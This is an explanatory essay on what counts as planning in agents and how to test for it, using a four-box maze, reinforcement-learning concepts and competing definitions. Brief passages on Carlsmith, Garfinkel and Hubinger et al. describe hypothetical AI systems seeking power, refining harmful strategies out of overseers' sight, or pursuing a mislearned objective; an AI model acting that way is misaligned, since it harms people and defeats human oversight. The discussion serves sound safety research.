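# What counts as planning in an agent, and how to test for it

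## What planning is and what it is contrasted with

Planning is working out a course of action before carrying it out. Psychologists study it in people and other animals, and neuroscientists look for the brain activity behind it. Computer scientists have written programs that plan since the late 1950s. Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, counts Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver as the first. In all this work, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do, whether a rat, a chess player, a robot or a piece of software.

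Planning is usually contrasted with behaviour that needs no working out, such as a reflex or a habit. The two can look alike from outside. A chess player who finds a strong move may have looked four moves ahead, or may have seen the position before.

### The working definition

Under a common working definition, an agent plans when it deliberates over a short sequence of steps before carrying it out. A plan is then a representation of a sequence of future actions. Researchers disagree about what else to require, but most accounts involve evaluation, comparison and recall.

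Suppose someone has two errands, collecting a parcel from an office that closes at five and buying frozen food. Evaluating a sequence means predicting where it leads and how good that would be. If the person goes to the supermarket first, the food will thaw in the car and the office may have shut. The person then compares this with the result of collecting the parcel first, which is better on both counts. They use recall twice, first to retrieve the knowledge behind the predictions (the closing time, the fact that frozen food thaws) and later, on leaving the parcel office, to remember that the supermarket comes next.

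In psychology, the store that holds the chosen steps is called working memory. Miller, Galanter and Pribram brought the term into the field in 1960 to describe holding goals and subgoals in mind while planning and executing complex behaviour, according to Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*. An agent doesn't have to keep its whole plan in memory as it acts. It can discard the rest after the first step and make a new plan from its new position, as many game-playing programs do.

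### A maze with four boxes

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does. A world model is stored knowledge that the agent can use to predict which state follows which action.

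Geffner describes the simplest planning setting, called classical planning, in which the agent knows its starting state s₀ and every action has one certain result. A function f, which is a minimal world model, gives the state f(a, s) that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ such that each action is possible in the state where it occurs, each next state is sᵢ₊₁ = f(aᵢ, sᵢ), and the final state is one of the agent's goals.

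A maze can also have rewards instead of goals. In one such maze, the agent starts at a junction where it can turn left or right. Each turn leads to a second junction with the same two options, and each of those turns ends at a box that gives a fixed amount of reward.

| First turn | Second turn | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 |
| Left | Right | 10 |
| Right | Left | 4 |
| Right | Right | 5 |

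An agent that plans stands at the first junction and uses its world model to predict where each sequence of two turns would lead. If it went left first, the two turns at the next junction would lead to payments of 0 and 10. If it went right first, the next two options would lead to payments of 4 and 5. The agent compares the four payments, chooses "left, then right", and turns left. At the next junction it recalls the second half of the plan (or looks ahead again) and turns right.

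The left turn is worth 10 to this agent, even though the two boxes beyond it average only 5, because the agent also controls the second turn. This process of generating several candidate plans, evaluating each and selecting the best is called search. Possible futures branch at every choice, so researchers often draw them as a tree and call the process tree search.

The maze also shows why the number of steps matters. Neither turn at the first junction gives a reward by itself, so an agent that counted only immediate rewards would value both turns at 0 and have no reason to prefer either. Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, in its section *Planning Horizon*, describes an agent that looks one step ahead as greedy or myopic, and reserves "non-planning" for one that does not consider the future at all. An agent's look-ahead depth is the number of future steps it takes into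 account, and a depth of two is enough for the four-box maze. In the textbook's examples, a doctor may plan for two stages, testing and then treatment, while a dog that turns and runs when its owner calls is acting for a reward some way off, though probably not months away.

### Choosing from stored values

A second agent makes the same left turn without considering any sequence of turns. It stores two numbers for the first junction, 10 for left and 5 for right, and turns left because 10 is larger. At the left-hand second junction, it compares 0 for left with 10 for right and turns right.

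Each of these numbers is a cached value, a stored estimate of how good an action is, with no record of what the action leads to. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes caching as attaching a single number to an action or situation to summarise its long-run value. The 10 at the first junction contains no information about a second junction or a box, so an agent could have that number and still be unable to answer "what happens after I turn left?"

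The agent can acquire such numbers by trial and error. A standard learning rule changes the stored value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s each time the agent takes that action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state the agent reaches, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest value stored for any action available there (zero once the run has ended). The fraction α sets how far the stored value moves towards the new estimate. Suppose that all values start at 0, that α is one half, and that the agent happens to go left and then right on its first few runs. The first run raises the value of the second turn from 0 to 5. The value of the first turn stays at 0, because all the values stored for the second junction were still 0 when the agent reached it. The value of the first turn rises to 2.5 on the second run and to 5 on the third. With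 more runs both values approach 10, and if the agent also tries the other boxes often enough, the value of turning right at the first junction approaches 5. Information about the rewards at the end of the maze moves back towards the start by one junction per run, without the agent ever looking ahead.

Daw and colleagues draw the same contrast using a common rat experiment. A hungry rat must press a lever, which delivers food to a tray, and then go to the tray to eat. A tree-search system represents four states and the moves between them, including the fact that going to the tray before pressing the lever yields nothing. A caching system stores only a number for each action in each state. At the start, pressing the lever has a 1 and going to the tray has a 0. Once the food has dropped, the two numbers are swapped. With either system, the rat presses the lever and then goes to the tray.

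Reinforcement-learning researchers call an agent model-based if it chooses actions by consulting a world model, and model-free if it chooses them using values or preferences stored from past experience. A model-free agent could store only a policy, such as "left at the first junction, right at the next", without estimating the value of either turn.

Reactive behaviour is action determined by the current situation, with no consideration of later steps. A habit is a learned response that the agent repeats without considering its present consequences. Reactive behaviour need not be learned. Geffner gives the example of an office robot whose programmer has told it to back up when it gets too close to a wall. He says an agent's next action can come from a response built in by a designer or evolution, from learning, or from computation using a model. He counts only the last as planning. He notes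 that the main weakness of built-in responses is that nobody can foresee every situation the agent will meet.

An agent that learns can still plan, as long as it learns a model. A rat that explores a maze and learns which turn leads where can use that knowledge to work out a route.

### Planning at the moment of choice and planning beforehand

The planner in the maze used decision-time planning, meaning it deliberated at the first junction to choose its next action. Background planning happens between choices. The agent uses its world model to generate simulated experience, from which it improves a policy that it later follows without deliberating.

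The learning rule above shows how this can work. After one run to the box with a reward of 10, the agent has a value of 5 for the second turn and 0 for the first. Suppose it also recorded where each turn led and what reward followed. While resting, it can replay those two turns from the record and apply the same rule to each replay as if it had made the run again. Enough replays bring both values close to 10, although the agent has visited the box only once. On its next real run, it looks up the stored value and turns left at once. An observer who looked only at that moment would see just a reaction, because the agent did its planning earlier.

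*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues published in February 2026, cites evidence that people simulate while deliberating over a choice, when they receive a reward, and during rest periods between trials. A fast choice may therefore still have involved planning.

An agent can also combine searching with consulting stored values. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a scheme called plan-until-habit, in which the agent searches a few steps ahead and relies on cached values for everything beyond. In the maze, such an agent might search one step ahead, using its world model to predict which second junction each turn leads to, and then look up the best value stored at each junction. It finds 10 on the left and 5 on the right, so it too turns left.

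### Why plans are usually short

An agent can rarely plan every step to the end, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With K options at each of N steps, there are K to the power N sequences. The maze has two options at each of two steps, so it has four.

| Options at each step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
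| 5 | 25 | 3,125 | 9,765,625 |
| 30 | 900 | 24,300,000 | about 590 trillion |

An agent can avoid some of this effort by noticing when different sequences lead to the same state, as they often do, and working out what follows from that state only once. But the number of states can also be enormous. Geffner considers problems in which a state is a combination of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a given block sits on another. Thirty such facts allow just over a billion combinations, and a hundred allow more than 10³⁰. A computer that generated ten million states a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to generate all the combinations of a hundred facts, roughly 300,000 times the age of the universe.

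Errors are another reason to stop searching early. Daw and colleagues point out that deep search takes a lot of memory and time and is prone to mistakes, and in their model the inaccuracy grows with each step. For example, if each prediction is right nine times in ten, independently of the others, a chain of five will be entirely correct about 59% of the time, and a chain of ten about 35%.

Long plans are still possible. Geffner argues that the difficulty of planning in general only rules out a planner that solves every problem efficiently, and that programs can handle very large problems if something directs the search. This is usually a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. For example, a program might search a map of North America for the shortest route from Los Angeles to New York. If it ignores New York's position, it will first find the best routes to every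 nearer city, including Mexico City. Adding the straight-line distance to New York as an estimate of the remaining distance directs the search north-east.

Brains seem to reduce the work of planning mainly by considering fewer possibilities. In *Planning in the brain*, Mattar and Lengyel (2022) review neural and behavioural data from several species and conclude that the evidence fits planning that is focused, depth-limited and serial, meaning that the brain represents some futures and ignores others, stops after a limited number of steps, and considers possibilities one after another. They add that current data are not enough to determine the finer details of the algorithm. Planning this way can miss good options. In the four-box maze, an agent that looked first at the box with a reward of 0 and therefore abandoned the whole left side would never find the 10.

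### What an observer can see

A planner in the maze turns left and then right, but an agent could make the same turns using cached values, only a stored policy, or a single step of lookahead followed by stored values. Even an agent that turned at random would reach the best box on one run in four. Repeated runs would soon distinguish the random agent from the others, but the others would keep making the same choices as long as the maze stayed the same.

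Kuperwajs and colleagues call planning "an internal and inherently unobservable process", and regard this as a core challenge in studying it. Some experiments try to make part of the process visible, for instance by having participants uncover the information they want piece by piece. The main method is indirect: researchers write a computational model of how the agent might choose, fit it to the agent's choices, and measure how closely it predicts them. In the unchanged maze, this method would give the planner and the caching agent equally good scores. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a situation where they would choose differently, such as the same maze after the payment in one of the boxes has changed.

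## Choosing a definition and seeing what it lets in

Researchers who agree about everything an agent does can still disagree about whether it plans if they define planning differently. The main definitions all exclude a lookup table and can all include a tree search. They differ over the cases in between, such as an agent that follows a memorised recipe, or a neural network that keeps revising one plan without comparing it with another. An observer who chooses a definition after seeing the results can often get whichever answer they prefer.

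### Generating and testing before acting

Gulz (1991), in *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon*, gives unusually exact conditions for planning. The agent must represent a starting situation and a goal, and generate one or more sets of instructions to itself for getting from one to the other. The instructions only have to be partially ordered, so some steps can have a fixed place while others come at any time. An instruction may specify an action ("turn left at the square") or only a subgoal ("get hold of a nutcracker"). The agent must generate the instructions before acting on them, and must accept or reject the steps it proposes.

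In one of Gulz's examples, a woman wants something to eat with her tea. The nearby shop is closed for a holiday and the supermarket would take too long, so she decides to bake scones with nuts. She has no nutcracker, but she remembers seeing a friend crack walnuts with a garlic press and decides to try it. She has a goal, a starting situation and a series of proposed steps, some of which she rejects.

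To do this, an agent must be able to represent situations that don't exist yet, predict what its possible actions would require and lead to, and consider an idea without immediately acting on it. Gulz does not require language or consciousness, and the agent does not have to carry out its plan. One of the examples is a man at work who thinks through what he would do if he found a burglar in his summer house.

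Much organised behaviour fails these conditions. Gulz calls a fixed sequence that a situation sets off a routine. For example, a *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the threshold of her burrow, goes inside to inspect it, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again, sometimes many times over. A program, in Gulz's sense, is more flexible because it has an overall goal and contains alternatives, such as one action for open ground and another for a confined space. A plan is a program that the agent has generated and tested for itself. An agent that merely activates a program it inherited, or learned by imitation or instruction, isn't planning.

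Planning also requires more than having a goal, because a planner compares the predicted results of actions it hasn't taken. Someone reaching for a piece of fruit may represent the result they want and correct their hand on the way, but they are comparing that result with where their hand actually is.

This is much narrower than the definition Miller, Galanter and Pribram gave in 1960, which covers any hierarchical process that controls the order of a sequence of operations. On their account it doesn't matter how the process originated, so most habits would have plans behind them. Gulz thinks their influence is a main reason broad definitions are so common.

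### Two senses of recall

The working definition includes recall, while Gulz excludes plans that an agent merely retrieves instead of making. The two are compatible because the recall in the working definition helps an agent make and carry out a new plan. The person with two errands, for example, recalled facts while making a plan and recalled the next step while carrying it out.

The same behaviour can therefore count as planned on one day and not on the next. Suppose a visitor works out a route back to her hotel, remembers it, and follows it the next evening without further thought. She planned the route on the first evening, but on the second she used a stored program, which may become a routine if she keeps using it.

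An agent can also plan by evaluating complete options that it recalls. Gulz describes a person who usually gets home from work by bicycle, by bus or in a colleague's car. She thinks through these options and decides on the bus. Nothing in her behaviour is new, but it counts as planning because she evaluated the options before choosing. If she knew that the bus drivers were on strike, she would rule out the bus, whereas someone who only repeated yesterday's bus journey would still walk to the stop.

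### Definitions based on outcomes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) quotes a shorter definition from Mattar and Lengyel, in which planning is selecting an action or a sequence of actions according to how desirable the outcomes are. This definition has no separate conditions about a goal or a starting situation. A single action is enough, so an agent that predicts only the immediate result of each option can qualify.

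Under this wording, it is unclear whether the caching agent from the four-box maze counts as planning. Its stored numbers summarise how rewarding the outcomes are, so on a loose reading it selects actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Mattar and Lengyel presumably do not intend to include it, since their review is about brains that represent possible futures. Bush and colleagues take the definition to involve forming sequences of actions and evaluating their consequences, which would exclude the caching agent.

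The glossary of the 2026 review by Kuperwajs and colleagues defines planning as making a decision by mentally simulating the future consequences of potential courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. (Expected value is the average payoff, weighted by probability. For example, a box that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 5.) This definition rules out an agent that only looks up numbers, because it simulates nothing. Selecting the highest value also implies that the agent has at least two courses of action to choose from.

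Taken literally, that last condition may exclude the woman with the scones, who stopped at the first workable idea and may have missed a better one. The review describes people who prune unpromising options and stop searching early, so "highest" has to mean the highest among the options they simulated, by their own estimates. Even then, someone who simulates one option and accepts it has not selected the best of several.

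Under another definition, common in neuroscience, planned choice depends on explicit consideration of possible courses of action and their outcomes, while habitual choice does not. This consideration makes planning useful because an agent can combine separate pieces of knowledge about what each action leads to and work out the value of a route it has never taken. But "explicit" is hard to apply. In a person, it might mean conscious or available for verbal report, both of which Gulz rejects as requirements. In a neural network, it might mean only that researchers can find the information in the network's activity.

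### Definitions for neural networks

Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that they could apply to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. They trained the network with model-free reinforcement learning and gave it no explicit world model. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually define decision-time planning as using such a model to choose actions, which would have ruled the network out without any examination of its internals.

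For Bush and colleagues, a planning agent must form plans, which they define as sequences of potential future actions. It must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, by any method, and the plans must influence what it does. They say their definition is not meant to cover background planning.

The researchers look for separate evidence of each condition. To find plans, they train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. To test whether the network evaluates plans, they look for signs that it avoids bad ones or improves them. To test whether plans influence behavior, they change the activity that seems to encode a plan and check whether the network then acts on the altered plan.

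Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separate having a plan from searching for one. A plan is simply a sequence of future actions. To define when a network represents one, let zₜ be its internal state at time t, sₖ a possible state of the game at a later time k, and aₖ the action the network takes then. The network causally represents its plan if a simple model m, such as logistic regression, meets two conditions:

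- **Prediction:** m can work out later actions from the network's present internal state with sufficient accuracy, so that aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) on average.
- **Causality:** when researchers change zₜ, the later actions change to match what m now predicts.

The model has to be simple because a powerful one might work out the solution itself. The causality condition matters because m also receives the future state. In the maze, m could learn that an agent at the left-hand second junction always turns right, and predict that turn without using zₜ. But if researchers change the agent's memory from "left, then right" to "left, then left" while it is at the first junction, and it ends up at the empty box, the memory was guiding it.

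Taufeeque and colleagues require more for search than for having a plan. The agent must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. A network could therefore have a plan without searching, and they concluded, with low confidence, that theirs did not search in this sense. The distinction is a fine one, since *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later described a mechanism that removes the last few steps of a blocked plan and lets an alternative emerge.

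### Whether planning has to improve the policy

Joe Carlsmith and Ben Garfinkel, who both write about AI risk, disagree about what a simulation has to change. They give their positions in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which contains Garfinkel's review of a report by Carlsmith and Carlsmith's replies.

Garfinkel describes planning as a process that uses a simulation to update a system's policy. He adds that people tend to use the word "planning" when the simulation seems internal to the system. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, simulates sequences of moves before choosing one, and he considers it natural to call this planning. Dactyl, a robot-hand system, practised handling a Rubik's cube in a simulator. This seems to him to be learning, because the simulator is outside the system. He acknowledges that the line between planning and learning isn't firm.

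On this view, a planner must be able to get better at some tasks without new experience of the real world. For example, someone who sets off at once on a series of errands might take an inefficient route, which a few minutes of thought would probably improve. Garfinkel therefore could not see how a feedforward network with fixed weights could plan, since it passes each input through its layers once and more time does not change its answer.

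Carlsmith replies that planning is about how a system decides what to do in a particular case. A fixed network could, within its layers, simulate the effects of several actions and choose one. Its mapping from inputs to actions would stay the same, but the decision would depend on the simulations. Garfinkel has since accepted that a feedforward network could plan in this looser sense if it had enough layers, though he thought eight was far too few.

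Carlsmith has suggested a way to tell the two senses apart. The system gets a problem, runs its simulations and answers, then gets the same problem again. Only the strict sense requires that the earlier simulations be able to improve the second answer. However, this test is stricter than Garfinkel's own examples. A search program that erases its calculations after every move would fail it, even though the program would still choose better moves when given longer to search. So anyone who adopts the strict sense has to decide whether a simulation's benefit must last beyond the current decision.

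Carlsmith worries that a system that predicts the effects of its actions may identify gaining power as a way to serve its objectives, however its policy came about. Garfinkel worries instead that people might not notice a system improving a harmful strategy inside a simulation that nobody could interpret, whereas they would probably get some warning if it learned the strategy by trial and error in the world.

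### Plans as commitments and plans as programs

The philosopher Michael Bratman is more interested in what a plan does after deliberation ends. He treats plans as intentions, which are commitments. Someone who has decided to fly on Tuesday does not reconsider every morning. The decision rules out a meeting on Tuesday and raises further questions, such as how to get to the airport. Plans can be partial, with details left for later.

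Looking ahead is therefore not enough to have a plan in Bratman's sense. A chess program may search millions of positions, play the best move, discard everything else and start again on its next turn. It deliberates, but commits to nothing beyond the move it has just made.

Philip Agre and David Chapman challenged a different assumption, that a plan is like a computer program and action results from running it. Gulz calls this the classical view in artificial intelligence, and groups Agre and Chapman with researchers who moved away from it. These researchers argued that nobody can fully specify a situation in advance, so agents have to respond to events as they arise. Lucy Suchman, an important influence on them, saw maps and recipes as standards that people use to judge their progress while they improvise. Agre and Chapman described planning as the "internalization of social communication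 about activity".

Gulz agrees that a plan does not produce behaviour by itself, but thinks that some of these researchers played down internal plans too much. Defining planning in terms of communication would also make it hard to study in animals that are not highly social. Gulz proposes instead that a plan organises behaviour at some level of generality, while routines and moment-to-moment perception supply the rest. Someone might plan to knock down fruit with a stick without planning how to grip the stick. An observer who takes this view would not expect every movement to follow from the plan.

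### Six cases

The differences are easier to see when every definition faces the same cases. Five of them can be agents in the four-box maze:

- The lookup table lists an action for each junction, which a programmer entered by hand.
- The stored recipe is the sequence "left, then right", which the agent memorised and now follows.
- The habit comes from cached values that the agent learned through repeated runs.
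- The tree search predicts the reward at the end of each route and picks the best.
- The policy trained on simulated experience improved while the agent was resting, and now responds without deliberation.

The last case is a network that holds one plan at a time. It predicts where the plan leads and changes any steps that fail, but never scores two plans against each other.

| Definition | Lookup table | Stored recipe | Habit | Tree search | Policy trained on simulated experience | Network refining one plan |
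|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working definition | No | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Gulz | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mattar and Lengyel | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Kuperwajs and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Explicit consideration | No | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Bush and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, represented plan | No | Yes | No | If it keeps the plan | No | Yes |
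| Taufeeque and colleagues, search | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Carlsmith | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Garfinkel, strict sense | No | No | No | Yes | If the simulator is internal | If extra time helps |
| Bratman | No | If the agent commits to it | No | If it keeps the plan | No | If it settles on the plan |

These verdicts apply to each agent while it is choosing in the maze. Some of the agents may have planned earlier, but only Garfinkel's strict sense also counts simulation that improved the policy beforehand.

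### Which conditions do the excluding

Most of the exclusions come from requiring an agent to evaluate actions by their predicted consequences. This rules out the lookup table, the recipe and the habit, which can all produce the right turns without predicting where a turn will lead. The only definition in the table that clearly accepts the recipe is Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a represented plan, which has no condition about evaluation. It requires the agent to have a sequence of future actions that guides it, and an agent with a recipe in memory has one.

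Prediction requires some knowledge of which events follow which, so in a broad sense every planner has a world model. A definition that requires an explicit model is narrower and would exclude the refining network if its knowledge of the game were spread through its weights, even if its predictions were accurate. That requirement describes how an engineer built a system, so it is a poor fit for a brain or for a network that learned to predict without a designer's help.

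Requiring several candidates excludes the network that refines one plan. Mattar and Lengyel concluded that brains consider possibilities one after another, so requiring candidates to exist side by side could exclude people. An agent can also consider candidates in succession without comparing them. If it rejects a route because a wall blocks it and then accepts the next route, it has tested two plans without ranking them. To choose the better of two workable routes, it would have to keep some estimate of the first while examining the second. The woman with the scones didn't need to do this, and it would be odd to say that she hadn't planned.

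Gulz does not count retrieved plans, which excludes the recipe. Requiring the agent to remember its new plan excludes a search program that starts afresh at every move, and Bratman's view excludes it too. Taufeeque and colleagues' causality condition has a similar effect, because if researchers alter the later steps of a plan and the program then recalculates them, its later moves will not follow the alteration.

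A minimum depth excludes agents that look only one step ahead. The working definition refers to a sequence, which implies at least two steps, while Mattar and Lengyel allow a single action. A plan-until-habit agent that searches only one step ahead therefore meets their definition but not the working one. The number of steps also depends on the description, so a minimum depth has no clear meaning until the observer has decided what counts as a step. For example, "go to the supermarket" may be one step in a plan for the afternoon and dozens in a plan for the journey.

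A definition that requires plans to influence action excludes agents whose plans make no difference to what they do. Bush and colleagues require plans to affect behaviour, and Carlsmith prefers to leave out systems that can generate plans but do not use them to pursue objectives. A program that writes a holiday itinerary on request could therefore produce an excellent plan without being a planner in Carlsmith's sense. Gulz, by contrast, counts the man who imagines confronting a burglar as planning, whether or not he ever acts on the idea.

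### What an observer could measure

Some of these conditions can be measured directly. To test whether extra time improves an agent's choices, an experimenter can delay the first action and count how often the agent then succeeds. To test for commitment, the experimenter can make an alternative slightly better after the agent has settled on a route. A committed agent should tend to keep to its route, while one that recalculates at each step should switch. Neither result is enough to establish planning, because many kinds of computation improve with time and a habit can also persist when something better is available.

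Researchers with access to a network's activity can measure the conditions for neural networks by recording how accurately a probe predicts later actions and how often an intervention redirects those actions. The definition doesn't specify what counts as "sufficient accuracy", so they have to set a threshold beforehand. They also have to decide which information to probe for, and a probe may fail only because they looked for the wrong information.

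Whether an agent selects the plan with the highest value is harder to check. An observer has to find the rival plans, their values and a link between those values and the choice. In people, researchers usually test this indirectly by fitting models to choices. In a network, they can search for the values inside. Taufeeque and colleagues did this without success, and note that the network might score plans differently from the way they looked for.

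For animals, Gulz relies mainly on two behavioural signs, flexibility and novelty. An agent behaves flexibly when it reaches the same goal under different circumstances, and novelly when it combines actions in a way it has not used before. Both signs can mislead. The commuter who thinks through her options and takes the bus has planned, though her behaviour is familiar, while trial and error can produce a novel action without any planning. An agent can also behave flexibly by following a large enough set of independent if-then rules, and a planner may carry out a good plan rigidly. Hesitation at a decision point adds some support, but is weak evidence by itself.

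Gulz quotes a more specific sign of planning from Anderson, in which the system lays out a sequence of intended actions, notices a conflict and changes the order. For example, someone who prefers to shop before collecting a parcel might collect the parcel first because the parcel office closes before the shop. To recognize this as planning, observers still have to know which order the agent would otherwise have preferred, and that it has not simply learned the reversed order.

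Definitions of planning that rely on explicit consideration or mental simulation don't include a way to measure either. To apply these definitions, an observer has to decide what counts as evidence, such as a verbal report, a pattern of brain activity or a change in behaviour.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

Gulz's definition suits comparisons between species because it requires neither speech nor consciousness and separates planned behaviour from inherited programs. Animal researchers often need to add a condition about when the goal matters, since preparing for tomorrow's hunger may require more than dealing with today's hunger.

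Kuperwajs and colleagues' definition suits research on human choices because it specifies a quantity to maximise, which researchers can put into a model and compare with people's choices. Mattar and Lengyel's is broad enough to organise a review of many experiments, but too loose to determine whether a particular agent plans. To determine that, an observer would have to add the requirement that the agent represents the outcomes when it chooses.

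For a trained network whose methods are unknown, Bush and colleagues' conditions are the most useful starting point, because they don't presuppose a particular algorithm and each can be tested with its own kind of evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a represented plan is better for narrower aims, such as reading a system's next moves in advance or redirecting them. Their definition of search fits only the claim that a system compares alternatives.

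Carlsmith's definition fits the question of whether a system might act on consequences its designers did not anticipate. Garfinkel's fits the question of whether a system could improve without further experience. Bratman's fits cases where other people need to rely on what an agent has decided, for example when two people divide a job and each has to trust the other to do their half.

Someone who only wants to know whether an unfamiliar agent plans can start with the three conditions that it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is guided by them. These conditions apply to animals and people as well as networks, though the evidence will differ. It helps to report separately how many steps the agent considered, whether it compared several plans, and whether it made the plan or retrieved it, so that readers who prefer a stricter definition can apply it to the same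 findings.

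## Listing what else could produce the same behaviour

Nobody can observe planning directly, so an observer should begin a test by listing the other processes that could produce the expected result and working out what each would do.

### A table of every response

The most extreme alternative to planning is a machine that looks up everything it does. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined one that could hold a conversation. Its builders write out every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block argued that two systems could behave the same way in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent, because different processing produced the behaviour.

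In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, makes it unintelligent. This disagreement matters less for planning, since the main definitions of planning already exclude a lookup table.

The practical problem with such a table is its size. Suppose signs at the first junction of the four-box maze show the reward in each box, and each reward is a whole number from 0 to 10 that changes on every run. The table then needs a first turn for each of the 11⁴ possible sets of rewards. Each extra turn in the maze doubles the number of boxes, which squares the number of entries.

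| Turns | Boxes | Entries needed for the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14,641 |
| 3 | 8 | about 214 million |
| 4 | 16 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 × 10³³ |

A planner in the largest of these mazes has only 32 payments to compare. Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of goals an agent could receive also grows doubly exponentially as the goals involve more successive steps.

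Block's argument needs only a machine that is possible in principle, but a real animal or program has limited memory. If it solves many problems that an experimenter picked at random from a very large set, it can't be relying on a table that covers the whole set.

Ruling out a table doesn't show that an agent plans, because a short rule can also handle problems the agent has never met. One such rule is to add up the payments on each side and turn towards the larger total. In the original maze, an agent using this rule would compare 10 with 9 and go left. If every payment between 0 and 10 is equally likely, the rule gives the correct first turn five times in six. It would get twenty in a row right about 3% of the time, whereas guessing would do so about once in a million attempts. An experimenter can detect the rule faster by choosing payments for which the rule and a planner would choose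 different turns, such as 0 and 10 on the left and 6 and 6 on the right.

### Copying a planner into a policy

A policy can also reproduce a planner's choices without storing each one. Someone runs the planner on many problems, records its choices, and trains a neural network to predict the choice from the problem. The trained network chooses in a single pass, often correctly even on new problems. DeepMind used this technique to train AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Its network learns to predict the moves that a tree search prefers, which improves the next round of searches. The network still plays well without the search, though not as well as with it.

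The copy and the planner may behave differently when something changes that the copy's inputs don't include. Suppose a network has learned to choose a first turn from the four payments on the signs, and someone locks the box with the largest payment. A planner that learns of the lock removes that route from its model, but the network receives the same four numbers as before and makes the same turn.

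However, a network that learned from a planner's choices may also have learned to plan, using its layers in the way Carlsmith described. So an observer can't tell how the network chooses just from knowing how it was trained.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) deals with this problem by defining optimisers according to their internal structure. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

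They wanted a structural definition because they worried about what a trained network would do in unfamiliar situations. A network that searches and one that follows learned rules might act identically throughout training. But if the searching network had learned the wrong objective, it could later find effective new ways of pursuing it, so the difference would matter even if behaviour during training hadn't revealed it.

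This definition is harder to apply than to state. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a post about finding search inside neural networks, discusses Abram Demski's distinction between selection, in which a system can generate and evaluate many options, and control, in which it produces only one. A thermostat is a standard example of control, but it could also be described as searching over two options, "up" and "down". The post also argues that a network with a fixed number of steps can only approximate an open-ended search, using a series of heuristics. A small, fixed search like the one in the four-box maze wouldn't have this problem. The post tries to define search in a way that covers every kind, but concludes that the definition is too broad to help anyone find one. It suggests looking for smaller operations instead, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options.

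### Storing where actions lead

The successor representation is a more realistic rival in people and animals. An agent that uses it stores predictions of which states it will visit later, separately from how rewarding those states are. It can learn these predictions by trial and error, much as other agents learn cached values. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give several versions. In the one that suits the maze best, the value of taking action a in state s is

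Q(s, a) = Σ H(sa, s′a′) R(s′a′)

Here R(s′a′) is the immediate reward for taking action a′ in state s′. H(sa, s′a′) is the number of times the agent expects to take a′ in s′ after starting with a in s, with later occasions usually counting for less. The sum runs over every pair of state and action.

The formula becomes simple in the maze. We label the boxes A, B, C and D from left to right, and treat opening a box as the only action with a reward. Runs are short enough that later rewards can count in full, so H is the probability that the agent will open a given box after its first turn. An agent that has learned to take the better turn at each second junction expects to open B if it first goes left, and D if it first goes right.

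| | Box A | Box B | Box C | Box D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Expected openings after turning left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected openings after turning right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of turning left is (0 × 0) + (1 × 10) + (0 × 4) + (0 × 5) = 10, and the value of turning right is 5. The agent goes left after a few multiplications, without considering the second junction or comparing routes.

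Now suppose someone empties box B and tells the agent. A planner looks ahead, finds nothing on the left and 5 on the right, and turns right at once. The successor agent changes the reward for B from 10 to 0. Its value for turning left falls to 0, so it also turns right at once.

An agent with cached values keeps going left. The value of 10 it has stored for turning left isn't linked to box B, so the news doesn't change it. With the learning rule and learning rate of one half from the earlier example, it takes three unrewarded runs for the value of turning left to fall to 5, equal to the value of turning right.

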